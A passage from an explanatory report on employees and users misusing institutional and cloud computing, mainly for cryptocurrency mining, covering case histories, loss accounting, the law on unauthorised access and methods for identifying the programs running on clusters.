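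After the last deployment, Baidu noticed that a large number of servers were running abnormally and traced the problem to An through its operation logs. Baidu hired an outside firm to examine the evidence, then went to the police, who were present when the company confronted him at work on 18 July. A Beijing court sentenced him to three years in prison, and he lost his appeal in 2020.

Udemans, writing for the news site TechNode, and Chiu, in *Baidu staffer jailed for mining US$14,000 worth of bitcoins with company servers*, instead put the mining between April and July 2018, on about 200 servers. CnTechPost's version is more convincing because it gives the times of the first and last deployments to the second, which suggests they came from Baidu's logs. It also accounts for the larger number of servers in the other two reports, since more than 200 downloaded the script. July may be the date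 of the confrontation rather than the end of the mining. The April date is harder to explain, unless it belongs to one of the later deployments.

Unlike a cluster user, An didn't need to submit jobs to a scheduler. Sending software to many servers at once was part of his job, so he could send the mining script the same way as legitimate updates. But search servers do much the same work every day, so Baidu's engineers presumably knew what normal load looked like, whereas the staff of a research cluster see new programs all the time.

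### Ether on Digital River's cloud account

Joshua Armbrust resigned in February 2020 from Digital River, an e-commerce and payments company in Minnesota. Between December 2020 and May 2021, he repeatedly logged in to the company's account with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers over the internet, and used the machines to mine Ether. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, describes the case in *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). He pleaded guilty to computer fraud in April 2025. *Cryptojacking Scandal* (2025), a blog post about the sentencing, reports that an internal investigation had uncovered the mining and that a judge gave him three years' probation and ordered him to repay more than $45,000.

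Armbrust was no longer an authorised user, so his case is weak evidence about how trusted staff behave, though it does show that a former employee could still get into a company account ten months after leaving. The case is also useful for estimating costs, because a cloud provider charges for each machine by the hour. Mining on a busy cluster makes other users wait, but a cloud customer can usually rent more machines, so the mining appears as a larger bill instead.

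### The known durations

The seven cases described so far have dates of very uneven quality:

| Case | Period of mining | Length | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | March 2012 to June 2014 | About 27 months | Exact days |
| Two NSF-funded centres | Unknown | Unknown | Probably over by June 2013; no start date |
| Harvard | Unknown | Unknown | Over by February 2014; no start date |
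| Sarov | May to September 2017 | Several weeks to five months | One judgment mentions only several weeks |
| CSIRO | January to February 2018 | Just over a month | Exact days |
| Baidu | 26 January to 30 May 2018 | About four months | Some reports give April to July |
| Digital River | December 2020 to May 2021 | Four to six months | Exact days |

Start dates are often the weakest part of the evidence. The earliest trace that investigators find proves only that the mining had begun by then, because the miner may have deleted older traces, as Berthaume did with his software, or the institution may not have kept its logs. The mining also can't have begun before the person had access. This leaves a narrow range of dates at CSIRO, since Khoo started work only in January 2018 and CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers* places the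 mining in January and February. The range is much wider at Baidu, where An had worked for more than a year before the first recorded deployment.

The amount of computing used doesn't show how long the misuse lasted either. The NSF Office of Inspector General estimated the cost of the Bitcoin mining at more than $152,000. At an illustrative price of five cents per core-hour, that would be about three million core-hours, which the user could have used up in six weeks on 3,000 cores or in four days on 30,000.

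### Why an average would mislead

Averaging the five known lengths would not give a reliable estimate of how long mining usually lasts, because the average would leave out cases that nobody discovered and cases that institutions dealt with privately.

Suppose that somebody has a 5% chance of discovering a miner in each week that the mining continues. Nobody has measured the real chance, and it must vary a great deal between machines. With this assumption:

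share still undiscovered after n weeks = 0.95ⁿ

Of the miners who keep going, 51% are still undiscovered after 13 weeks and 7% after a year. The institution takes 20 weeks on average to find a miner who never stops.

If the chance of detection is 5% each week, someone who stops after four weeks has an 81% chance of escaping (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). This assumes that nobody searches old records afterwards. An institution that does search them may still find the miner, as the NSF user's home institution did once it had a name to look for.

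Suppose 50 of 100 miners stop after four weeks and the other 50 continue until the institution catches them. If it catches only about nine of those who stopped, the 59 known cases would have an average length of about 17 weeks. The average for all 100 would be about 12 weeks, because the 41 miners who escaped detection all stopped after four.

The error can also go the other way. Schemes that are very hard to detect may still be running when the cases are counted, so the count may also leave out the longest ones. Both errors probably occur, and seven cases are too few to tell which is larger.

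Berthaume's case is a good reason not to assume the same discovery rate for every machine. If the weekly chance of discovery were 5%, only about one miner in 400 would go undiscovered for 27 months, compared with nearly a third if it were 1%. The chance on his server was probably much lower than 5%, although he may just have been lucky.

### How long other workplace fraud lasts

Statistics on workplace fraud in general are far better. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years.

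The median duration also rose with the culprit's position, from 8 months for ordinary employees to 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. The miners described here were mostly ordinary employees or contractors, so 8 months is the fairer comparison. Four of the five mining cases with known dates ended within six months. Mining may be easier to notice than a falsified invoice because it keeps the machine busy and needs a continual connection. But with so few cases the difference could easily be chance, especially as there are no known durations for the cases at the two NSF-funded centres and Harvard.

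If a third of frauds are discovered within 26 weeks, as in ACFE's figures, and the chance of discovery stays constant, that chance is about 1.5% a week. At this rate, about 2% of frauds would last more than five years, but the actual share was 5%. Some frauds are evidently much harder to find than others, and the same is probably true of mining. ACFE's cases also include only frauds that somebody discovered, so its median has the same weakness as an average for mining.

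Tips revealed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest from customers, vendors and anonymous sources. In the known mining cases, fellow users may have helped expose only the one at Harvard, and that is an unconfirmed rumour. A colleague may see a false expense claim or hear a supplier complain, but a program on a distant server is visible mainly to people who look at its load or network traffic.

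Surveillance and monitoring uncovered few of ACFE's cases, but did so after a median of 6 months, compared with 12 months for tips and 24 months for frauds that came to light through the police. Some of this difference may arise because monitoring finds the frauds that are easiest to see. ACFE groups theft and misuse of equipment together as noncash assets, a category with a median of 12 months, and doesn't give a separate figure for computing time.

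### What the miners gained and what the institutions lost

Both the proceeds and a stated loss are available for four of the cases:

| Case | Proceeds | Stated loss | Proceeds as a share of loss | What the loss seems to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two NSF-funded centres | 78 bitcoins, valued at $8,000 to $10,000 | Over $152,000 | 5–7% | Computing time |
| CSIRO | A$9,420 | A$76,668 | 12% | Computing power and other costs |
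| Digital River | $5,895, or over $7,000 | $45,270 | 13–16% | Extra cloud charges |
| Baidu | 100,000 yuan | 27,000 yuan | 370% | An outside investigation |

The number of bitcoins in the NSF-funded case comes from the inspector general's closeout memorandum, and their value comes from CoinDesk. CoinGeek, citing The Sydney Morning Herald, gives the exact figures for CSIRO. The Australian Federal Police rounded these figures and called their A$76,000 a minimum. The same comparison can't be made for the Federal Reserve because Bialek's office could not determine how many bitcoins Berthaume had earned. The proceeds at Harvard and Sarov are also unknown.

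In the first three cases, the institution's stated loss was roughly six to twenty times what the miner gained. Most of this gap probably arises because research computers are expensive for their ability to do many things besides mining, and that ability earns a miner nothing. The NSF user gained the least relative to the loss, and he was mining Bitcoin when chips built for that purpose were arriving. Khoo and Armbrust chose coins better suited to the machines they used.

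The proceeds were also well below the value of the computing in a much larger fraud against cloud companies, though the gap was proportionally smaller. Charles Parks, who was a customer and not a member of staff, obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*.

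The value of the proceeds also depends on the date of valuation. A valuation of $8,000 to $10,000 for 78 bitcoins implies a price of about $100 to $130 each, roughly the market price in mid-2013. The coins would have covered the stated cost of mining them at about $1,950 each, a price Bitcoin passed in 2017. Covering the cost would not have made the conduct more acceptable, since the user had no right to gamble with the centres' computing time.

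The figures for Armbrust's proceeds may differ for a similar reason. The blog gives $5,895, but prosecutors said when announcing his plea that he sold the Ether for more than $7,000. The price of Ether rose steeply while he was mining, so the lower figure might be its value when he mined it and the higher one what he received, though this is only a guess.

### Pricing the same hours in different ways

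A stated loss can be misleading unless the institution explains how it priced the computing. Take a cluster like the University of Bath's, with 3,000 cores and a purchase price of £1.2 million. Suppose electricity, staff and upkeep cost another £300,000 a year, the machine lasts five years, and its cores are busy 80% of the time. A miner uses 1,000 of the cores for 30 days, or 720,000 core-hours.

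Full-cost pricing spreads everything the institution spends over all the useful hours:

cost per core-hour = (£1.2 million + 5 × £300,000) ÷ 105 million core-hours = about 2.6p

On this basis, the mining cost about £18,500. The institution would have spent most of that money anyway, since it had already bought the machine and hired the staff.

The marginal cost is only what the institution paid because of the mining. If a busy core draws five watts more than an idle one, including the power for cooling, the miner used an extra 3,600 kilowatt-hours. At 15p per kilowatt-hour, that costs £540. The loss calculated by the other method is 34 times as large for the same month of mining.

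Neither figure measures the research that the mining displaced. If the 1,000 cores would otherwise have stood idle, the mining displaced no research, and the loss was close to £540 plus the cost of the investigation. If scientists were waiting to use the cores, the institution lost up to 720,000 core-hours of research, and £18,500 is a reasonable starting point for their value. The harm could be greater if the delay made somebody miss a deadline, or much smaller if the work just finished a day later.

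The NSF estimate seems to price the computer time at full cost. insideHPC's *Researcher Suspended for Mining Bitcoins with NSF-Funded Supercomputer* (2014) quotes the inspector general's report to Congress, which describes the misuse as over $150,000 in "NSF-supported computer usage". Information Age similarly describes the CSIRO loss as supercomputing time. The published figures don't include a separate value for the research that the mining displaced there.

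Digital River's loss is easier to interpret because the company presumably had to pay AWS for the extra machines. A cloud customer's marginal cost is the provider's price, which already includes hardware, staff and profit. Only the increase in the bill counts as a loss. The security company Trend Micro found that running one cloud machine at full load raised its monthly bill from about $20 to $130, so mining on a machine the customer already rented would have cost about $110 a month. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, but its calculation is easy to check against a provider's prices.

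The cost to an employer is lowest when the miner installs separate equipment. *Wind farm worker sentenced after turning turbines into a secret crypto mine* (Cluley, 2025) describes a technical manager who was sentenced to 120 hours of community service for secretly connecting three mining rigs at two Dutch wind farm sites. If the rigs were his own, the company's direct loss was mainly electricity.

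### Why Baidu's loss was smaller than the proceeds

Sources disagree about what the 27,000 yuan in the Baidu case paid for. CnTechPost reports that Baidu paid it to an outside firm to extract and analyse samples and logs, trace the source and write a report. BestHub's *When Ops Turn Rogue*, a condensed version of a Chinese trade article, also describes it as the price of forensic services. Udemans describes it as the cost of additional resource use. If Udemans is right, the employee earned almost four times what his mining cost the company.

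CnTechPost's version is probably right, because the list of services is hard to explain if the money went on electricity. In that case the stated loss includes nothing for computing. The amount alone doesn't rule out electricity. If all 155 servers had mined from the first deployment to the last, they would have run for about 460,000 server-hours, and 27,000 yuan would be a plausible bill for the extra power.

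Pricing the server time at full cost would very likely reverse the ratio. The proceeds come to about 0.22 yuan, or three US cents, per server-hour, and owning and running a data-centre server costs several times that. The comparison is rough because An added servers over time and the servers were also running Baidu's search engine.

The 100,000 yuan figure is also incomplete, because it covers only the bitcoins An had sold. He still held nearly three more. CnTechPost estimated that he had obtained four or five in total, which would mean he had sold fewer than half.

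Baidu's 27,000 yuan, like the recertification bill at Sarov, measures what the institution spent after discovering the mining, not how much computing the miner used. Core-hours or GPU-hours are a better starting point for comparing two cases because they don't change with the price of a coin or the method of accounting. On a cluster, the scheduler's records can also show whether jobs that could have used the same nodes were waiting at the time. If none were, the miner probably displaced little research, even if the full-cost figure is large.

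## Judging side projects and the claim that it was research

Cryptocurrency mining is fairly easy to judge, because the user gains money and the grant plainly doesn't cover it. Diverting computing time out of curiosity is harder. In two American cases, from 1998 and 1999, Aaron Blosser and David McOwen used workplace computers to work on mathematical problems, apparently not for money, and both came under criminal investigation.

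### Prime numbers on US West's computers

Blosser, a 28-year-old consultant, worked for a supplier to the telephone company US West. He was an enthusiast of the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, whose volunteers lend spare computing time to look for prime numbers that are one less than a power of two. He remotely installed the search program on 2,585 of US West's computers and used 10.63 years of processing time, according to an Associated Press report that Geiger (1998) copied to a mailing list. "All that computational power was just too tempting for me," Blosser told The Denver Post.

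The 10.63 years works out to only about 36 hours per machine. The trouble came from the network. *Prime time for hackers is over* (Thieme, 1998) reports that Blosser had misconfigured the program to check for network activity every two seconds instead of every 20 minutes. If all the machines had run at once, they would have made about 1,300 checks a second instead of about two. Computers in Phoenix that normally found a telephone number in three to five seconds took up to five minutes. US West had to reroute customers' calls to other states, and the delays nearly closed its Phoenix centre.

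Tech Monitor reported a milder slowdown, from 15 seconds to a minute. It also reported that Blosser insisted the program ran only when processors were idle. He may have been right, but a program that uses only idle processors can still clog a shared network.

US West's security team discovered the program on 27 May 1998 and traced it to a terminal in one of the company's offices, where they found Blosser. Thieme reports that his name and email address were all over the software, so identifying him must have been easy. But the FBI's search warrant also alleged that he had obtained the passwords to 15,000 workstations and sent much of this material onto the internet, which would be far more serious than a search for primes.

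Blosser lost his job, and the FBI took his computers. Plus' *Perilous primes* notes that he also found no new prime. US West pressed for a prosecution, but prosecutors had not charged him when journalists covered the case that autumn. It is unclear whether they ever did, so the case does not show how a court would treat such conduct.

### Code-breaking at a Georgia college

McOwen looked after computers at DeKalb Technical College, a state-run college in Georgia. Harrison (2001) reported that in 1998 McOwen learned of distributed.net, a non-profit group whose volunteers lent idle computers to test an encryption method called RC5. He installed its software on college machines early in 1999. The college suspended him in January 2000 and he resigned, but in 2001 the state charged him with one count of computer theft and seven of computer trespass, which together carried up to 120 years in prison.

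*Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case* (Bonisteel, 2002) reports that the state put the damage at hundreds of thousands of dollars by assuming that the software used 59 cents' worth of bandwidth every second. At that rate the total would pass $1 million in 20 days, and the software had been there for most of a year. The state must have counted only a small part of that time, so its figure is hard to take seriously as a measure of loss.

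In January 2002 McOwen pleaded guilty to all eight felony counts. The judge gave him a year's probation on each count and 80 hours of community service away from computers, and ordered him to pay the college $2,100, according to the Georgia Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (2002). The state presented the plea as an admission of guilt. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported McOwen, called it a face-saving deal for the state. Under Georgia's law for first offenders, McOwen would end up with no criminal record. Tien thought prosecutors would have struggled to prove that McOwen knew he lacked permission, but without a trial, no court tested that argument.

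Bonisteel noted that in the month McOwen was suspended, the San Diego Supercomputer Center was issuing press releases about its own part in the same code-breaking challenge. The calculation was equally valuable in both places, but the San Diego center had evidently chosen to take part, whereas in Georgia a technician had made that decision for the institution.

### Why such cases seldom become public

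Neither man used a research cluster. A side project on a cluster at a university, a national laboratory or an AI company is probably less likely to reach the press. An unapproved simulation looks much like an approved one and doesn't need to connect to a mining pool. A manager who notices it may settle the matter by talking to the person or closing the account, and an employer gains nothing from publicity. If the project succeeds, it may become an official one, and then nobody has a reason to ask how it started.

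Researchers who study companies have found that such work is common. Utrecht University's *Underground innovation* describes interviews and a survey of research and development staff at Ford's sites in Germany and the UK. Between 2018 and 2021, 45% of them had projects that management had not formally commissioned. One trainee had cut a test procedure from five hours to five minutes and told nobody, because he thought he had only solved his own problem.

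### The case for tolerating unapproved work

Management researchers use the word "bootlegging" for work that employees pursue without approval but for their company's benefit. *Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) excludes hobbies from the definition, so the searches for primes and encryption keys would not count as bootlegging. A scientist who uses a few thousand node-hours on a promising idea that no grant panel has seen would come much closer to fitting the definition.

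The argument for tolerating side projects is that new ideas look weak at first and committees tend to reject them. An employee who works unofficially can collect evidence before anyone judges the idea. An engineer told Criscuolo and colleagues that management had rejected a product he and a coworker proposed because it thought consumers would hate it. The two made it by hand and gave it to ten people, and nine thought it was fantastic.

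The company in the study, which the researchers call Neptune, is a large technology multinational. It gave staff no working time for their own projects and audited how they spent their hours. After 35 interviews, the researchers surveyed all 600 of its senior scientists and engineers in 2010. Of the 408 replies, 238 were complete enough to use. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about running "pet projects", and estimated what share of the working week they spent on unofficial work, then and three years earlier. The researchers compared these answers with managers' annual ratings of each person's contribution to new products and processes. About a quarter of the sample had the top rating.

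In 2007, staff spent an average of 14% of their time on unofficial projects. An increase from 14% to 23% was associated with a 17% higher probability of a top rating in 2010, after adjustment for seniority, motivation, past ratings and other factors. With the questionnaire measure, a comparable increase was associated with only a 6% higher probability. The researchers calculated both figures for a hypothetical employee at headquarters who had already earned a top rating two years before, so the effect might be quite different for a less successful colleague.

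The benefit was also limited to units that already performed well or where colleagues did a lot of bootlegging. During the period studied, Neptune introduced stricter reviews of early ideas. Staff who increased their unofficial work over that time were less likely to earn the top rating.

Criscuolo and colleagues conclude that bootlegging improves performance, not that good performance leads to bootlegging, because time spent bootlegging in 2007 predicted later ratings, while ratings in 2008 and 2009 did not predict time spent bootlegging in 2010. The evidence is suggestive, but respondents had to recall their working week from three years earlier, and talented people might both bootleg more and earn better ratings. Respondents had also been at Neptune for nearly 20 years on average, and the survey would have missed anyone who left after a secret project went badly.

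Before this study, most research on bootlegging covered one or a few cases, as Masoudnia (2012) observed. Later work is broadly favourable:

- Globocnik, Peña Häufler and Salomo (2022), in *Organizational Antecedents to Bootlegging*, surveyed 930 people in 124 firms and found that firms with more bootlegging had newer kinds of innovation in their portfolios. New is not the same as valuable, however.
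- Huang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *Bootlegging and Individual Innovation Performance*, found that the gains went to people with high creativity and high status.
- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Bootleg Innovation Behavior on Employees’ Interpersonal Relationships*, found that bootlegging raised a person's status but also led envious colleagues to exclude them.

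Some Ford employees took on unofficial projects simply to explore. De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025) found in *The nature of underground innovation* that these projects do not spread through the company unless the developer also wants to change how the company works. The Utrecht researchers say that unofficial projects did not come at the expense of formal assignments, but Ford funded the study, and the employees themselves were presumably the main source for that claim.

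### The case against

Bootleggers at Neptune mainly used their own working hours, but a side project on a supercomputer uses node-hours that nobody else can then use. A researcher who charges side work to a project's allocation uses up its quota, so colleagues on that project lose computing time first. An administrator who starts programs outside the scheduler takes capacity from everybody.

On a busy machine the effect on other users can be surprisingly large. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one server and jobs that arrive at random:

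average wait = average job length × (share of time busy ÷ share of time idle)

If the machine is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four job lengths. If side projects raise use to 90%, the average wait rises to nine. Real clusters run many jobs at once and order them by priority, so the numbers will differ, but waits grow much faster than use when a machine is nearly full.

It also matters who decides whether a side project is worthwhile. Blosser was not a neutral judge of whether finding a new prime justified any risk to US West's telephone service. At Neptune, a bootlegger who wanted the company to adopt an idea eventually had to convince managers, but a cluster user need never show the results to anyone. If every user of a 3,000-core cluster followed Neptune's average and spent 14% of their computing on private ideas, those ideas would take up 420 cores without anyone having compared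 them with the jobs in the queue.

Many users could also have asked permission or found the computing elsewhere. Thieme pointed out that distributed.net had broken a government-approved code with volunteers' machines, so Blosser did not need US West's. David McNett of distributed.net said, "I question Blosser's judgment, not his motives."

The research on bootlegging strongly supports letting people try things before they can prove their value, but gives much weaker support for letting them do so secretly on a shared machine. None of these studies measured what other people lost because of the projects.

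### When misuse is not unauthorised access

A user can break the terms of an account without breaking the law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to exceed authorised access to a computer. The Supreme Court interpreted that provision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for money. He had valid access, but his department allowed searches only for law enforcement.

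The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Van Buren had not exceeded his access. LexBlog's *Supreme Court Adopts Narrow Reading of the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) explains that the court treated access as a gate that is either up or down. Someone who enters a file or database that is off limits to them breaks this part of the law. Mann's *Justices narrow federal computer-fraud statute* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote that it does not cover people with "improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them".

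The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalize very ordinary computer use. The dissenters relied partly on the ordinary property principle that permission to use something for one purpose is not permission to use it for another, according to a summary from the Federalist Society. The majority did not decide whether only a technical barrier can put a computer or file off limits, or whether a written policy can too. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had urged the court to require a technical barrier, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

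A researcher who runs a private simulation from a valid account probably has authorized access to the machine. The provision also fits such cases poorly, because it concerns people who obtain information, not people who use processor time. Someone who borrows a colleague's password is in a much worse legal position, so the allegation about 15,000 passwords could have mattered more to Blosser than the prime search.

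The same problem arose before *Van Buren*. The NSF Office of Inspector General found too little evidence of unauthorised access to prosecute the Bitcoin miner at the two NSF-funded centres, although no user of either centre was allowed to mine.

Prosecutors elsewhere have used offences that turn on something other than a closed gate:

| Type of offence | Case | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Federal Reserve (conversion of government property); McOwen (computer theft) | Whether the person took or used what belonged to someone else |
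| Trespass | McOwen | Whether the use went beyond the owner's permission |
| Impairment | CSIRO | Whether the person's changes made the system work less well |
| Control | Baidu (illegal control of a computer system) | Whether the person made the machines obey without permission |

*Van Buren* interprets one federal statute, so it doesn't limit other laws. The same side project could be a breach of policy in one place and a felony in another. An institution can usually discipline a user in either case, and it shouldn't treat a decision not to prosecute as proof that the use was acceptable.

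### Questions for an investigator

An investigator has to decide whether the work fell outside the grant and, if it did, how serious that was. It helps to ask these questions in order:

1. Was the purpose written down? The investigator should read the grant application, the job description and the rules the user accepted. If they cover the work, it was not diversion, however odd it looks. If they are vague, or the user never saw them, the user deserves the benefit of the doubt.
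2. Did the user disclose the work? An email to a supervisor before the first job is worth far more than an explanation after someone has asked.
3. Who gained? Money is the obvious gain, but a user may also have wanted a publication, a prize or a reputation.
4. Who was displaced? The queue records and any complaints from those weeks should show whether others had to wait.
5. Was anything hidden? Deleted files and disguised connections are bad signs. Silence is weaker evidence, since Neptune's staff kept quiet about work they meant to benefit the company. Nor does a job name like "test" prove much.
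6. Does the output match the explanation? Someone who did research should have input files, results and notes, even if the idea failed.

The answers come out very differently for Blosser and for the NSF user:

| Question | Blosser's prime search | The NSF user's Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | His work for US West did not include it | The computing time was for NSF-funded projects |
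| Disclosure | He never asked permission | He explained only when staff contacted him |
| Gain | No money; perhaps credit for a discovery | 78 bitcoins |
| Displacement | Telephone staff and their customers | Unmeasured, but over $152,000 of computing |
| Concealment | His name was in the software | Perhaps, through a mirror site in Europe |
| Output | A prime-search program, as he said | Coins, not research results |

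Blosser diverted US West's computers to his own project, which did more visible harm than most of the mining cases. But his explanation is credible, and his motive makes him less blameworthy, though it does not reduce the harm. US West had good reason to remove him even if he never committed a crime. The password allegation needs a separate investigation, because an honest interest in primes would not excuse it.

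The NSF user's claim that he was doing research fails mainly because his output doesn't support it. People do study mining, but a real test would normally produce measurements, and he could have used Bitcoin's test network, where the coins have no value. It is also hard to see why a test would need to run at two national centres while he mined a second currency at his own institution.

The hardest case would be a scientist who ran an unapproved simulation under their own name and got sensible results. The investigator would then have to rely mostly on the wording of the grant and on which other users had to wait. The dates on the files also matter, because a user who has been questioned can write a convincing research plan in an evening.

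## Checking what jobs on a cluster are really doing

An investigator can ask a user for input files and notes, but only once something has drawn attention to that user's jobs. In the known mining cases, this was usually a strange connection or a slow machine. An operator can check jobs routinely using several kinds of record, from the names users give their jobs to the electricity a rack of nodes uses.

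### Job and file names

Program names are the easiest thing to check. Copos and Peisert note that applicants for computing time usually have to list the programs they expect to use, so an operator can compare that list with the scheduler's records. But users choose those names freely.

A program's recorded name can be accurate and still not show what a job is doing. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for identifying software on clusters, points out that when someone runs a Python script, the recorded name is only that of Python itself. Some centres also log which of their ready-made software packages each user loads, but a package may load by default or because the user copied a colleague's script.

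Names work fairly well for statistics on software use, because most users have no reason to disguise what they run, but they are weak evidence about a user who has a reason to.

### Network records

Network equipment can record which computers exchange messages, when, and how large the messages are. It can't read encrypted messages, and most mining pools now offer encryption. Many organisations block the known addresses of mining pools, but pools change their addresses, so somebody has to keep updating the list.

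In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) look instead for a pattern in the traffic's packets, the small units in which a network carries data. They compared about 766,000 packets of mining traffic, covering seven currencies, with about 803,000 packets of ordinary traffic from 25 users. More than half of the mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than a tenth of the ordinary ones. Their software examines ten packets at a time and uses their size and timing to classify them as mining or ordinary traffic.

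Two measures describe how well such a test works:

precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms

recall = correct alarms ÷ all the real cases

Shi and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.99 on precision, recall and F1. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. A test that flags everything, for example, has perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 score is low.

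Shi and colleagues also added a second check, which contacts each suspicious address, greets it as a miner would and tests whether the reply follows the format of a mining pool. It got a recognisable reply from 147 of 149 pool addresses. They report that this check brought false alarms below 5%, compared with an industry average of around 30%, but that comparison doesn't show how much the check improved their own system. The ordinary traffic also came from a general collection, and traffic on a supercomputer that moves huge scientific files may look quite different.

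A network record identifies a machine, but staff still have to find out what is on it. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes a university where staff inspect a machine after a notice from another institution, traffic to a mining pool or odd behaviour by the machine. They look for mining files, scheduled tasks and traces in the command history. On a cluster, staff can usually use the scheduler's records to narrow the search to the users who had that node at the time. These methods don't help much in detecting an unapproved simulation.

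### Processor counters

Processors contain counters for internal events, such as failures to find data in fast local memory. Mining is so repetitive that its counts form a steady pattern.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, used this pattern to recognise mining. (In their title, HPC stands for hardware performance counters, not high-performance computing.) On two laptops, they ran mining programs for 11 currencies and 11 other demanding tasks, including a molecular simulation, video encoding and a game. For each sample they recorded 28 kinds of event, ten times a second for 30 seconds. Their classifier separated mining from the other tasks almost perfectly, and five seconds of data were enough. It also recognised Bitcoin mining programs that were not in its training data.

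A profile from one laptop worked on another with the same processor but was useless on one with a different type of processor. This is less of a problem for a cluster, which may have thousands of identical nodes. A bigger problem is that the 11 tasks cover very little of what scientists run. Half of the samples were also from mining, far more than would be likely on a real machine.

### Power measurement

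A computer's power use rises and falls as a program calculates, waits and moves data. Copos and Peisert tested whether these changes could identify the program. They published the study in 2020 but did the work between 2015 and 2017, so it is an early result.

They put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran benchmarks, which are test programs that imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each. They then trained a classifier on short stretches of the recordings. Ten programs ran long enough to score. With only one program on the rack at a time, the results were:

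| Benchmark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MINIFE | 100% | 100% |
| BT | 94% | 97% |
| LU | 89% | 100% |
| SP | 94% | 84% |
| MG | 100% | 55% |
| EP | 51% | 76% |
| CG | 50% | 3% |
| IS | 17% | 100% |

The classifier did best on programs that used a lot of power or had a distinctive rhythm. Recall alone can mislead, because the classifier found every sample of IS, a program that sorts whole numbers, but about five out of six samples it labelled as IS came from something else.

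A real rack usually runs several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert imitated this by adding recordings of current together, which is reasonable because the currents of separate nodes add up. Average accuracy fell as they added programs, but they could still identify MINIFE with precision and recall of about 93% alongside ten others.

The tests did not include a mining program, so the study doesn't measure how well the method catches miners. The method can identify only programs it was trained on. Copos and Peisert don't consider this a critical limitation, because at many centres 10 to 50 applications make up 60–80% of the work. But mining would fall within the other 20–40%, which is still a lot of computing.

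Much of the later work concerns GPUs, which can report their own power use and temperature. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes readings from a single GPU. A stand-in for AI training drew 349 watts and heated the chip to 66°C in about two minutes. An attack that repeatedly accesses memory kept the GPU just as busy but drew only 237 watts, so the two programs could be told apart by their power use but not by how busy the chip was. The test also included a stand-in for a mining program, but a real miner would probably keep the GPU fully busy, and this one did not.

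Other researchers use similar measurements for different purposes. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) offers 3,430 labelled jobs for testing methods, but every job ran one of ten types of neural network. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups GPU programs that behave alike so that a centre can predict their power use, with an average error of 4% across 18 workloads. Such similarities help with managing power but make it harder to identify programs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) treats GPU measurements as a supplement to stronger evidence of what a machine is running.

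### Comparing program files

An operator can also examine the program file itself. The usual way to recognise a file is by its hash, a short code computed from its contents. Identical files have identical hashes, but changing even one bit changes an ordinary hash completely, as *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) explains. An ordinary hash can therefore find an exact copy of a known mining program but not a slightly newer version. Scientists also modify and rebuild their own programs all the time, and each new build would look like unfamiliar software.

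A fuzzy hash gives similar files similar codes. SSDeep, a common tool that security researchers use to find variants of malicious software, works like this:

1. It cuts the file into pieces. The contents determine where each cut falls, so a small insertion near the start leaves most of the later pieces unchanged.
2. It hashes each piece separately.
3. It joins the results, in order, into one string of characters.
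4. To compare two files, it counts the characters it would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn one string into the other.
5. It converts that count into a score from 0, for no similarity, to 100, for files that are effectively identical.

Suppose one file produces the string KQRTMZ and another produces KQRXMZ. Only the fourth character differs, so the files probably share most of their contents. Ordinary hashes of the two files would look unrelated.

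Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, used fuzzy hashes to classify 5,333 program files from 92 scientific applications on a cluster at the University of Basel. They hashed each file's raw contents, its readable text and the names of its functions, which are the named sections of a program's code. Function names were by far the most useful because they tend to stay the same between versions. For two versions of a program called OpenMalaria, the function names had a similarity score of 79.

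Jakobsche and Ciorba kept about a fifth of the applications out of the training data to imitate software that a centre has never seen. The classifier reached an average F1 score of 90% across all categories. It labelled 75% of the unfamiliar files as unknown and the rest as familiar applications. Its precision on the unknown category was 92%, which implies that it labelled about 3% of the familiar files as unknown.

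Some of those errors came from the labelling rather than the classifier. One application appeared in two folders, "Augustus" and "AUGUSTUS", and the researchers' procedure treated them as different software. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because all the files came from software that the centre had installed, and none of it was illicit.

The results also depend on the classifier's confidence threshold for matching a program to a known application. A higher threshold would catch more unfamiliar programs but raise more false alarms about ordinary ones. An operator who compares files directly faces the same choice, since, as *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) notes, someone has to decide what score counts as similar.

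### The SIREN trial on LUMI

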